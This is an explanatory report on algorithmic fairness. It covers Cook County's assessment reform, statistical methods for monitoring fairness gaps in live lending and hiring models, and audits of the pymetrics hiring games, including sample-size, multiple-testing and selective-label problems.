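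Liu divided each home's assessed value by its sale price. If the tax is fair, this ratio should be about the same for cheap and expensive homes. Liu then measured the slope of the logarithm of the ratio against the logarithm of the price within each township. A negative slope means the county over-assessed cheaper homes relative to expensive ones. Chicago's slope in 2020 was −0.43, so a home that sold for twice as much as another had a ratio about 26% lower. Part of any such slope comes from noise in sale prices, because a home that happens to sell for an unusually high price looks both expensive and under-assessed. Changes in the slope are therefore more informative than its distance from zero.

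With a simple before-and-after comparison, Liu could have mistaken the effects of the pandemic for those of the new system. Liu instead uses a difference-in-differences design, subtracting the change in the suburbs' slope from the change in Chicago's over the same months. The main analysis covers 176,567 sales of single-family homes between 2018 and 2022. It assumes that without the reform the slopes would have moved in parallel, as they roughly did before 2021.

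Over-assessment in Chicago halved, which corresponds to an average rise of 0.216 in the slope over the next two years. The improvement appeared in the first quarter and did not fade. It also remained after appeals, even though owners of expensive homes appeal more often and win larger reductions. The average error in assessed values fell from 40% in 2018 to 28% in 2021. Liu attributes the fairness gain to this improvement in accuracy, because the old models applied one formula across a whole township and so pulled the assessed values of cheap and expensive homes towards the middle.

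The statistical evidence is weaker than the number of sales suggests, because the reform reached only three areas. The p-value is 0.03 in Liu's preferred test and 0.08 without neighbourhood racial composition. Two other checks are reassuring. The slope barely changed when the same assessor used older methods to revalue the northern suburbs in 2019 and the southern ones in 2020, so new management alone probably does not explain Chicago's gain. In 2024 the county revalued Chicago without the special correction for cheaper homes that it had used in 2021, and about 70% of the improvement since 2018 remained.

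The results for race are less certain. Among homes of equal price, the old system gave lower values to those in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents. The reform seems to have narrowed that difference, but the estimate is imprecise and similar changes followed revaluations elsewhere in the county.

The northern suburbs had little to gain. Their average error was already 17.1%, which the new system cut only to 15.9%, and their slope was about half as steep as Chicago's. The southern suburbs are more puzzling. Their slope in 2017 was −0.46, slightly worse than Chicago's, yet the new system had no detectable effect there in 2023.

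Liu's explanation begins with prices, which nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022 for homes in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter for those in the most expensive fifth. Suppose the county values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $500,000 home at $500,000. If the cheaper home's price rises to $120,000 and the other's doesn't change, the unfairness disappears without any action by the assessor. This is how the southern slope moved from −0.46 to −0.38 while the 2017 values were frozen.

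A better model could fix less of the −0.38 slope than its size suggests. Liu separates differences between neighbourhoods from differences among homes in the same neighbourhood, where chance variation in sale prices has the most influence. By 2022, cheaper neighbourhoods were no longer over-assessed relative to expensive ones. The remaining disparity was among homes in the same neighbourhood, which is the hardest part for any model to reduce.

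When the boom ended in 2023, price growth in the cheapest southern neighbourhoods fell to 4%, from 24% in 2021 and 19% in 2022, and was lower than in the most expensive ones. The new values were too high, relative to those elsewhere, in the places that had been rising fastest. In Chicago, where prices in cheap neighbourhoods kept rising faster than in the rest, the same system set values too low in the fastest-rising places. Some of Chicago's fairness gain therefore came from a forecasting error that happened to favour cheaper homes. This part of the explanation is more tentative, because the error separated the fastest- and slowest-rising southern neighbourhoods by only about 4%, and Liu could not establish why the 2023 revaluation failed to improve accuracy.

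### Should audits follow the market?

Liu concludes that fairness audits "should run on the market's clock, not the calendar's". The southern suburbs do show that an audit triggered only by system changes can miss drift, since the slope moved by nearly a fifth while the system stayed the same. Drift can also go the other way, as in earlier research Liu cites on Detroit, where assessments became sharply harder on cheaper homes as prices fell faster than assessed values.

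The argument against auditing on a fixed schedule is weaker. The southern slope took up to three years to move by 0.08, so annual auditors would have had several chances to detect the change. The largest change in the study, Chicago's 0.216, came from replacing the system, and an auditor who watched only prices could have missed it. Research on Philadelphia that Liu cites found that more frequent reassessment improved fairness, although unevenly, which suggests that a more frequent schedule can also help. Liu acknowledges not having shown that a market trigger works better than regular audits.

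Vermont has tried something similar for property revaluations. The state used to order a town to revalue its homes when total assessments differed from market value by more than 15%. Valley News reports that lawmakers dropped this trigger because surging prices would have forced many towns to repeat revaluations they had just done. They kept a second trigger, based on how unevenly a town values its properties, and added a six-year cycle. According to the Vermont Department of Taxes' *Final Report Pursuant to Act 68 of 2023* (2024), 135 municipalities were under orders to revalue, but only about 19 a year had been completing the work, which left a backlog of about seven years. A boom sets off triggers in many places at once, and the state had too few appraisal firms to respond. According to the report, a regular cycle should attract more firms by making their work predictable.

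Vermont's experience is stronger evidence against using market triggers to start large, labour-intensive jobs than against Liu's idea. The trigger Vermont abandoned did not measure fairness. It could fire if every home in a town gained 30% in value, even though each owner's share of the town's tax would be unchanged. The trigger that lawmakers kept is closer to Liu's idea. Even with the new cycle, the Vermont League of Cities and Towns expects places with intensive redevelopment to need extra revaluations. The evidence best supports combining a schedule with a trigger, so that an operator measures gaps regularly and orders a fuller audit early if they change.

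### From property tax to hiring and credit

Drift is unusually easy to measure in Cook County. A home's sale price shows its market value whether the assessor set the tax value too high or too low, while lenders and employers rarely have such a complete record of outcomes. The county also values every home, so it has nothing like a changing pool of applicants. The study's strongest result is about the owners of cheaper homes, who are not a protected group, so it concerns wealth rather than race.

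The mechanism applies best where outputs stay fixed for long periods, as with insurance premiums and loan terms. It applies less well to hiring, because a screening model produces a new score for each applicant. Drift in hiring is more likely to come from changes in the applicants, in base rates or in how well a CV indicates ability. The size of the effect in Cook County can't be used to estimate its size in either field.

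In both cases, a new model is hard to judge from a single launch. A bank that replaced its lending model just before a recession could blame the model for a gap that the recession caused, or credit it with closing a gap that would have closed anyway. Unless the bank introduced the model in some regions before others, it would have no comparison like Liu's to separate the model's effect from other causes.

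## How is fairness monitored in live use?

Fairness monitoring means measuring fairness gaps on live decisions, either continuously or at regular intervals. Operators need it because a test before launch cannot catch a gap that opens later. The calculations are mostly differences between two percentages, but it is hard to find enough people whose group and outcome are both known for those percentages to be reliable.

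### From a decision to an alert

A bank that monitors its lending model for fairness starts by logging every application. The log holds the inputs, the score, the model version, the threshold and the final decision, including any change a loan officer made. Without the version and threshold, staff could not tell later whether a gap between groups came from a change in who applied or from a software update. The bank then adds each applicant's demographic group, ideally as reported by the applicant, and hides it from the model and the loan officers. Months or years later, it adds whether the borrower repaid.

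At set intervals, the bank calculates each gap over a window, such as the past month or the latest 1,000 decisions. A short window shows a new problem sooner but includes few people, while a long one includes older decisions that can make the problem harder to see. If a gap exceeds a limit the bank chose in advance, the software alerts someone with the authority to act.

Staff first check the data for faults, such as an import that logged some applications twice. They then look at each group's rate, because a gap can shrink when the better-treated group starts doing worse, as Ceross and Zhu (2026) point out in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*. They also check what people applied for. Suppose the bank approves 80% of car loans and 40% of business loans in both groups. If three quarters of group A's applications are for car loans, compared with one quarter of group B's, the bank approves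 70% of group A and 50% of group B. Comparing people who applied for the same kind of loan removes this gap, although the bank may still want to know why the applications differ.

Some measures are ready on the day of the decision, and others may never be.

| Measure | Data needed besides group membership | When it is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, impact ratio | Decisions | At once |
| Average score | Scores | At once |
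| Precision | Outcomes of selected people | After the outcome period |
| Calibration | Outcomes of people at every score level | After the outcome period, often only for selected people |
| True and false positive rates | Outcomes of selected and rejected people | After the outcome period, sometimes never |

Tools for continuous checks are less common than tools for one-off tests. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that the open-source toolkits AIF360 and Fairlearn give only a snapshot of a model's fairness. A 2017 checklist for production systems includes seven monitoring tests, none of which covers fairness. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify does recalculate bias measures for each scheduled window of live data, and it sends an alert when a window's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range.

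### How many people it takes to see a gap

Suppose a hiring model selects 50% of group A, but its selection rate for group B has fallen from 50% to 40%. The employer wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no gap. The number of people it needs from each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 384,

or about 390 with a slightly more exact formula. The 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The middle term reflects chance variation in the two rates, and the last is the square of the gap.

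If each group has 50 decisions a month, collecting 390 per group takes about eight months. If group A has 500 a month and group B still has 50, group A adds little noise, so about 210 decisions on group B are enough, which takes a little over four months. Detecting a smaller gap of five points takes nearly 1,600 decisions per group, or more than two and a half years at 50 a month.

Comparing error rates takes even more applicants, because each rate is calculated from only some of them. To detect a difference between true positive rates of 70% and 80%, the employer needs about 290 qualified applicants from each group. If 30% of applicants are qualified, that requires about 980 applicants from each group, or 20 months of decisions, not counting any wait for outcomes.

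With 50 decisions per group in a single month, a test can reliably detect only gaps of about 27 points or more. When a group is too small for a test to detect its disparity, which Ferrara calls a "no-power zone", the absence of an alert is not evidence of fairness.

Small samples also produce apparent gaps between groups whose true selection rates are the same. If the true rate is 50% in both groups, and each has 50 decisions a month, the measured gap will average about 8 points, ignoring its direction. The impact ratio will fall below 0.8 about one month in four. Chance differences in opposite directions would average out over time, but not if a dashboard records only the size of each gap. Ceross and Zhu calculate that the average spurious gap is still 2 points with 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other.

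### The cost of looking every month

If an employer runs twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If it checks five independent gaps each month, the chance is 95%. The employer could divide the 5% among the twelve tests, but each test would then need about 75% more data to have the same chance of finding a real gap.

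Factories have long used the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, for quality control, and it also works for fairness gaps. Each month, the operator subtracts an allowance from the gap and adds the result to a running total, which never goes below zero. With an allowance of 5 points and an alarm at 10, a gap of 8 points every month gives totals of 3, 6, 9 and 12, so the alarm sounds in the fourth month. An operator who checked each month separately might have dismissed all four gaps as noise. In the master's thesis *Towards Fair ML* (2023), Kruyt compared five monitoring methods on thirteen kinds of artificial bias and found CUSUM among the three most effective.

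The operator sets a CUSUM chart's alarm level by deciding how long the chart should run, on average, before a false alarm. A lower level catches real changes sooner but causes more false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026) measures both effects for gaps between patient groups in clinical models. It presents the work as an initial probe, well short of a validated clinical tool.

### Betting against fairness

Other methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator looks. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe one in terms of an imaginary sceptic who starts with $1 and bets that a model is unfair. Decisions arrive in pairs, one from each group. Let a be 1 if the model selected the person from group A and 0 if it didn't, and let b be the same for group B. After each pair,

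new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (a − b)].

The sceptic must choose the stake λ before seeing the pair. A positive stake is a bet that the model favours group A, and a negative stake is a bet that it favours group B. With a stake of 0.2, the sceptic's wealth rises 20% if the model selects only the person from group A, falls 20% if it selects only the person from group B, and otherwise stays the same. The monitor raises an alarm if wealth reaches $20.

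If the two selection rates are equal, a − b averages zero and no choice of stakes gives the sceptic an edge. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 5%, even over an unlimited run of decisions. If it were higher, the sceptic could stop at $20 and finish with more than the starting $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. To keep the false alarm rate to at most 1%, the operator would set the alarm at $100.

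When the true selection rates are 50% and 40%, the best fixed stake is 0.2, and the sceptic reaches $20 after about 300 pairs on average. In practice, the best stake is unknown, so Chugg and colleagues start with a stake of zero and adjust it after each pair, keeping it between -0.5 and 0.5. This takes longer than using the best fixed stake from the start, but adjusting the stake matters when a gap opens late. A sceptic who staked 0.2 throughout 1,000 fair pairs would typically have less than a hundredth of a cent left, and would then need about 1,300 unfair pairs to reach $20.

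Experiments on credit, census and health insurance data compared betting with conventional tests. Repeating an ordinary test after each batch, without adjustment, was occasionally faster than betting, but only with a false alarm rate above 50%. Tightening the test after each batch controlled false alarms but delayed detection. Betting stayed within its false alarm limit and was almost always the fastest method at any given false alarm rate.

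The guarantee holds only if the new pairs are random draws from the applicants in each group, or if the operator knows how likely each person was to enter the sample and weights the results accordingly. The test may miss a gap that opens briefly and closes again. An alarm is evidence only that the rates differ, which is a weak finding if base rates differ too, so one version of the test tolerates gaps up to a chosen size. This version takes longer as the true gap gets closer to the tolerance. Finding a 10-point gap with a 5-point tolerance takes roughly as much data as finding a 5-point gap with no tolerance.

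*GAAVI* (2026) extends this approach with sequential tests for gaps that depend on other characteristics. These tests could reveal unequal treatment that affects only older applicants, for example. Their guarantees are approximate and improve with more data. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) extends the approach to test whether a lending model's scores still separate good loans from bad ones. The test takes each month's number of defaults as given, so a general rise in defaults does not trigger it.

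Companies already use related methods in online experiments, according to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), but they seem to be adopting them more slowly for monitoring. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) presents these methods as the theoretical foundation for monitoring risk decisions, but uses fixed thresholds in its own evaluation.

### Running estimates with error bounds

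A betting test raises an alarm but does not directly estimate the gap. Runtime monitors, which come from research on checking software while it runs, update an estimate after each decision. The simplest, described by Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) in *Algorithmic Fairness*, keeps a running average with a margin of error.

The margin depends on what the operator wants to guarantee. A "pointwise" guarantee means that, at any one time, the interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. The margin after t decisions is then √(ln 40 / (2t)), or 4.3 percentage points after 1,000 decisions. But an operator who checks the interval after every decision is almost certain to see it miss the true value eventually. A "uniform" guarantee means there is a 95% chance that the interval always contains the true value, and it widens the margin after 1,000 decisions to 9.4 points.

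*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for the margin of error on the gap between two groups. By these formulas, a pointwise margin narrows to 10 points after about 740 decisions per group, and a uniform one after about 3,700. At 50 decisions per group a month, the uniform margin would take about six years to narrow that far. The formulas allow for the worst possible variation, so they are much more cautious than many systems need. The monitors are better suited to a large bank, where their speed also helps, since each update took less than a millisecond in the paper's experiments.

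These monitors also rely on the system's underlying probabilities staying the same, so they are poor at detecting drift. If a 10-point gap opens after 10,000 fair decisions, the running average of the gap is still below one point after 1,000 more. Measuring only recent decisions helps, but it widens the margin of error. Cano and colleagues show that no monitor can support claims about the long run without some assumption about change, because a system that has behaved well so far could start behaving differently.

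Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, built a monitor that processes events as they arrive. It links events about the same person, such as a risk score and a later arrest, then updates each group's rates and raises an alarm when the gap exceeds a limit. To prevent false alarms at the start, it adds imaginary people to each group:

estimated rate = (number selected + γ × κ) / (number of people + κ).

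Here γ is the rate the operator expects and κ is the number of imaginary people. With γ at 50% and κ at 100, a group in which the model selected 8 of the first 10 people gets an estimate of 53% instead of 80%. This adjustment can also hide a real gap between groups. If the model selects 25 of 50 people from one group and 10 of 50 from the other, the estimates are 50% and 40%, so the gap appears to be 10 points instead of 30. The method has no general limit on false alarms, and the researchers suggest choosing the settings by simulation.

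Baumeister and colleagues replayed the COMPAS records from Broward County in date order, as if the monitor had been running at the time. A defendant counted as a non-reoffender only after two years without a new offence, so the monitor could not produce a result for the first two years. It then detected a gap of more than 10 points in false positive rates in under a month. They consider the initial wait fairly unimportant for a tool with a long life. But each new false positive rate describes people scored at least two years earlier, so if the tool became less fair, this measure would always take at least two years to show it. *FairMon* (2026) adds charts to the method and connects it to an EU database of moderation decisions by large online platforms, where the decisions themselves are available without such a wait.

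### When group membership is unknown

These methods all require the operator to know who belongs to which group. US lenders, for example, generally may not ask applicants their race except on mortgage applications, so analysts often estimate it from surname and address, using census figures on how common each surname is in each racial group and on the racial makeup of each neighbourhood.

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 40% to group A, so the odds that the applicant belongs to group B are 1.5 to 1. If members of group B are a third as likely as members of group A to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the odds fall to 0.5 to 1, a probability of one in three. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group. It also works poorly where groups share many surnames, as Black and white Americans do.

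Random errors in assigning people to groups make a gap look smaller. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with selection rates of 50% and 40%, and the method puts 20% of each group in the other. The measured rates are then 48% and 42%. The apparent gap is 6 points instead of 10, and detecting it takes about 1,080 people per group instead of 390.

Errors related to the decision can make the gap look larger than it is. Suppose the method labels everyone in group A correctly but mislabels 200 of group B's 1,000 members as group A because they live in wealthier, mostly group A districts. If the model selects 60% of those 200 and 35% of the other 800, the measured selection rates are 52% for group A and 35% for group B, a gap of 17 points. An operator can check for such errors by asking a sample of people for their group and comparing the answers with the estimates.

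An exception in the EU's AI Act allows the processing of special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health, to detect and correct bias. The exception is now in Article 4a, which is cited in the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It replaces Article 10(5), which covered only high-risk systems. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the exception now extends to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. The processing must be strictly necessary, a test that lawmakers restored after the European Commission proposed requiring only that it be necessary. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. Sex and age are not special categories, so an employer that monitors only those traits does not need the exception. Employers that do use the exception will still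 lack data that applicants decline to give.

### When outcomes are missing

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Outcomes known only for the people a system selected are called selective labels. Cano and colleagues note that the classic version of the lending problem instead assumes the bank learns whether people repay, whatever it decides. In the following example, the bank cannot see the rows marked with an asterisk.

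| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved and repaid | 630 | 360 |
| Approved and defaulted | 70 | 40 |
| Refused, would have repaid* | 70 | 340 |
| Refused, would have defaulted* | 230 | 260 |
| Repayment rate among approved | 90% | 90% |
| True positive rate* | 90% | 51% |

The model turns away almost half of the reliable applicants from group B, but the bank can't see this in its records. They show that it approves 70% of group A and 40% of group B, and that borrowers from both groups repay equally often, which could make the difference in approvals look justified. If only 400 people in group B would have repaid, instead of 700, the true positive rate would be 90% in both groups. The bank's records would be exactly the same, so no statistical test on them can distinguish the two cases. An analyst who calculated the true positive rate from these records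 would get 100% for both groups, because the bank approved every borrower known to have repaid.

The bank could find out by lending to a random 5% of the people it would otherwise refuse. In group B, that means 30 loans. If 17 borrowers repay, the bank can estimate with 95% confidence that about 230 to 450 of the 600 refused applicants would have repaid, which puts the group's true positive rate between 45% and 61%. Group A's rate cannot be below 68%, even if everyone the bank refused would have repaid. Thirty loans are therefore enough to show a gap in this case, but they are expensive. If a bad loan loses six times what a good one earns, the 13 defaults wipe out the profit on the 17 good loans and 61 others.

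In the calculation, each of these borrowers represents 20 refused applicants. Chugg and colleagues' test can use such weights, but only if everyone has some chance of entering the sample. A bank that never lends below its threshold does not meet this condition. Their upper bound on the average detection time also grows at least as fast as the square of the largest weight. A bank that halved its random lending to save money could therefore need about four times as many observations before it could rely on an alarm.

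## What does a fairness audit do, and what can it miss?

A fairness audit examines how a system treats different groups at one point in time, using stated criteria. When monitoring software flags a gap between groups, auditors work out whether the gap is real, what caused it and whether the operator can justify it. They also examine systems that nobody monitors. Their conclusions depend heavily on choices they make before calculating anything, such as which applicants to count as one group.

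### The steps, with one example

Suppose a company uses a screening model for a warehouse job and a finance job, and an auditor has to find out whether the model treats Black and white applicants equally.

The auditor first defines the decision to audit, which here is whether the model passes an applicant on to a recruiter. Finding no bias in the model would not show that the recruiters' own decisions are fair. The auditor also chooses the unit of analysis, meaning which decisions to count together. These could be the decisions for one job, one employer or every client of the firm that sold the model.

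Next the auditor gets the operator's log of decisions for a fixed period and each applicant's race, and counts the incomplete records. The auditor should choose the groups and measures before seeing the results, because someone who tries ten measures and reports the best one can make almost any system look fair. In this example nobody knows which applicants were qualified, so the auditor can compare selection rates but not error rates.

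| | White applicants who passed | Black applicants who passed | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 200 of 400 (50%) | 360 of 600 (60%) | 0.83 (white) |
| Finance | 300 of 600 (50%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | 0.70 (Black) |
| Both jobs pooled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

The model's selection rates appear exactly equal across racial groups when the warehouse and finance results are pooled, but the model fails the four-fifths rule in finance. The warehouse results don't help a Black applicant for a finance job.

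The auditor then checks whether chance could explain the finance gap, usually with a two-sample z-test. If the groups have selection rates s₁ and s₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, and p is the share of all applicants who passed, then

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

In finance, 440 of 1,000 applicants passed, so p is 0.44 and the bottom of the fraction is about 0.032. The gap is 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15, which makes z about −4.7. If the model passed both groups at the same rate, z would fall outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time and would be at least 4.7 from zero about three times in a million. The warehouse gap is also too large to attribute to chance (z is 3.1 in the other direction), but its impact ratio is above 0.8.

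With a tenth as many finance applicants, 30 of 60 white applicants and 14 of 40 Black applicants would pass. The impact ratio would still be 0.70, but z would be only −1.5, so the auditor could not rule out chance. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to work out beforehand how many people an audit needs, including when one group is much larger than the other.

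After examining smaller subgroups, the auditor looks for causes. The auditor might compare the groups on each input to see which inputs lower Black finance applicants' scores, and ask whether the employer has validated those inputs or considered a procedure with a smaller gap. The final report should give the number of people in each group, the missing data, the size of each gap with a margin of error (in finance, 15 points, give or take about 6) and whatever the auditor did not examine. The report covers one version of a model over one period, so an operator that changes the model needs new evidence.

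### Who carries out the audit

*An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022) uses the auditor's access to divide hiring audits into internal audits by a company's own employees, cooperative audits in which outsiders work with the company, and external audits by people fully independent of it. Companies often commission and pay for cooperative audits.

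| | Internal | Commissioned | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual access | Code, data and staff, even before launch | Whatever the contract allows | Public information, or data the company volunteers |
| Main advantage | Staff can fix problems before anyone is harmed | Outsiders can check the company's claims against its code | The company does not choose the questions |
| Main weakness | Managers can ignore or bury the findings | The company helps set the scope, and the auditor may want more work | Auditors may be unable to see the decisions that matter |

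A company has more reason to let outsiders examine its system when it is confident in the system than when it suspects a problem. The systems that outsiders have examined may therefore be better than average.

### Two examinations of pymetrics

The hiring vendor pymetrics screened applicants with short online games instead of CVs. One game involved popping balloons to measure appetite for risk. For each client, the company recorded the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in a role and trained a model to tell them apart from other players. The model recommended applicants who played like those employees.

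The company also tried to remove bias before launch. It tested each model on a separate reference set, which typically had more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each group. If the impact ratio was below 0.8 at either of two cut-offs, the company searched for a fairer model or abandoned the attempt.

In 2020 pymetrics paid outside researchers to check this process. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) report in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that they received source code, records of seven client projects and the full data for one of them. They tried to get a biased model through the checks by feeding in manipulated employee data, but failed. The software did not stop staff from uploading an untested model, but the company required a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the researchers considered reasonable protection. They concluded that pymetrics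 had passed the audit.

The auditors took steps to stay independent. Their university received the money as a grant before they delivered any findings, and the contract let them publish negative results after giving the company 30 days to fix problems. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results. The audit's scope was a bigger limitation. The auditors had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule as the standard or examine combinations of race and sex. They also did not check how models performed after launch or whether the games predicted success at work, and they could not establish that the reference set resembled the people who would apply.

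Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million real applicants to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor supplied the data voluntarily. It could ask the researchers to delete confidential information from a draft, but could not veto their findings.

When the study pooled all positions, it found no adverse impact, the same result the company's own researchers had reported earlier. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. The study then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. It left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, and corrected for the number of tests.

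| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact, before correction | 136 | 75 | 46 | 17 |
| Positions with adverse impact, after correction | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) | 6 (0.80%) | 4 (0.46%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% | 1.56% | 0.82% |

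If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the failing positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have advanced. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, states that 26% of Black applicants applied to a failing position, but that figure is the share of applications. The share of applicants is 30.7%.

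The summary's explanation for the pooled result is a model that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs, as in the worked example above. In the real data, only four positions had an adverse impact on white applicants, so exact cancellation is probably not the main cause. It seems more likely that many positions with small gaps diluted the fewer positions with large ones. Bommasani and colleagues argue that US guidelines call for a job-by-job comparison, and they criticise New York City's audit guidance for appearing to let auditors merge data across employers.

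About 60% of applicants had no race on record, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they undercounted the harm. They probably did undercount the people and positions affected, but the 10.62% figure could be too high or too low, because the employers that allowed the question may differ from those that did not. Many of the jobs were also outside the United States (London was the most common city), where the four-fifths rule was not necessarily the legal standard.

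Models that passed before launch but failed afterwards most likely did so because the applicants differed from the reference set, since an unchanged model's impact ratio depends on who applies. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) acknowledged that applicant pools vary and said it checked its models often after launch. The company told Wilson and colleagues that it replaced any model that failed these checks. It may have later replaced the models used for some of the 82 positions, but by then people had already applied. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026).

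The cause of the gaps is less clear. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026) with the researchers, Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. The balloon game, for example, might measure how poor someone is, since people who can't afford a loss may take fewer risks. She also suspects that the employees the models were trained on were not very diverse. The study has no causal evidence for either idea. It also has no data on job performance, so it can't establish whether the employers could have justified the gaps or found a fairer model that worked as well.

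### Rejected everywhere

An auditor who works for one employer can't see whether the applicants that employer rejects are also rejected elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues could follow applicants across employers. They found that 10% of those who applied to four positions, and 4% of those who applied to ten, were not recommended for any of them, which they call "systemic rejection".

Some people will be that unlucky by chance. The models turned down 41.8% of applications on average. If every position did so independently, about 3% of people with four applications would be rejected by all four, and about 0.02% of people with ten would be rejected by all ten. The researchers used a more careful baseline, which allows for each position's own rejection rate, and the observed rate was still higher for every number of applications. The figure for ten applications comes from only 522 people, so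 the 4% is about 21 of them. More than 35,000 people applied to exactly four positions, which makes the 10% much more reliable. (84% of applicants applied only once.)

The vendor stored each person's gameplay for 330 days and reused it for later applications. Lichtenberg writes that someone who applies to two of its clients gets the same score twice, but this is true only if both clients use the same model. The researchers found 42 models used by more than one employer. More often, employers used different models based on the same gameplay, so a person who scored poorly on one model was more likely to score poorly on the next.

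It is harder to show that relying on a single vendor caused the excess. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections across those companies matched the baseline. But the experimenters had designed the fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, while real applicants vary in ability. Independent human recruiters who could all recognise a weak candidate would also reject the same people more often than chance predicts. The researchers acknowledge that their lack of data on applicants' quality affects this finding, though not the one on adverse impact.

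A simulation provides some evidence on whether these people were unsuited to every job. The researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants and obtained results for 939. Every one got a recommendation from at least 52 models, but applicants could not have known which models those were. When the researchers drew positions at random from those that similar applicants had tried, a person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

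People who are rejected by every employer may have no protected trait in common. If so, every employer could pass a fairness audit while still rejecting the same people.

### Small groups and many tests

Checking race and sex separately can miss a problem that affects only certain combinations of them. Suppose a model selects 30 of 100 Black women, 70 of 100 Black men, 70 of 100 white women and 30 of 100 white men. It selects half of the applicants of each race and half of each sex, so neither check shows a disparity.

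The pymetrics data contain a less extreme example. An auditor who looked only at sex would have found almost nothing, because only 0.56% of women's applications went to positions with an adverse impact on women. But 43.84% of Black women's applications went to positions with an adverse impact on Black women, and the figure for Black men was 35.43%. Both are well above the 25.87% for Black applicants as a whole, partly because each group is compared with the most selected group, and the most selected combination of race and sex usually has a higher selection rate than the most selected race.

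Some combinations include too few people for any result to be conclusive. If a model rejects half of all applicants, the chance that it would reject all of a particular group of four is 6%, even if it treats them like everyone else. An auditor who uses a 5% significance threshold could never conclude that the model is biased against a group that small. With a group of five, the chance falls to 3%, so five rejections would be enough. If the model rejects 90% of applicants, the group would need at least 29 people, all of them rejected. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates such limits for different group sizes and rejection rates.

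*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends that auditors report these groups as unresolved, along with their size and the smallest gap the test could have detected. Auditors who suspect harm can collect more data, combine similar groups or examine how the system reaches its decisions. For example, a rule that rejects anyone with a two-year gap in employment may deserve scrutiny for its effect on disabled women even if only six of them applied.

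Testing every combination of groups produces false alarms, just as testing every month does. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 subgroups, so even if the model is fair to all of them, the auditor should expect about two false findings at the usual 5% significance level. If the auditor reports only the most striking gap, it will often be due to chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% false-positive rate among the tests, which keeps the chance of even one false finding to at most 5%. With 40 subgroups, each test then needs about twice as many people as it would without the correction. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) recommends the correction only for groups that do not overlap. However, the 5% limit also holds for overlapping groups, although the correction can then be stricter than necessary.

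Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is more lenient. It limits the expected share of findings that are false, instead of the chance of having any. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% × 1/m, the second with 5% × 2/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. The auditor finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and counts that result and all those before it as findings. Suppose five tests give these results:

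| p-value | Limit | Uncorrected | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | Finding | Finding | Finding |
| 0.012 | 0.02 | Finding | Finding | No |
| 0.021 | 0.03 | Finding | Finding | No |
| 0.045 | 0.04 | Finding | No | No |
| 0.300 | 0.05 | No | No | No |

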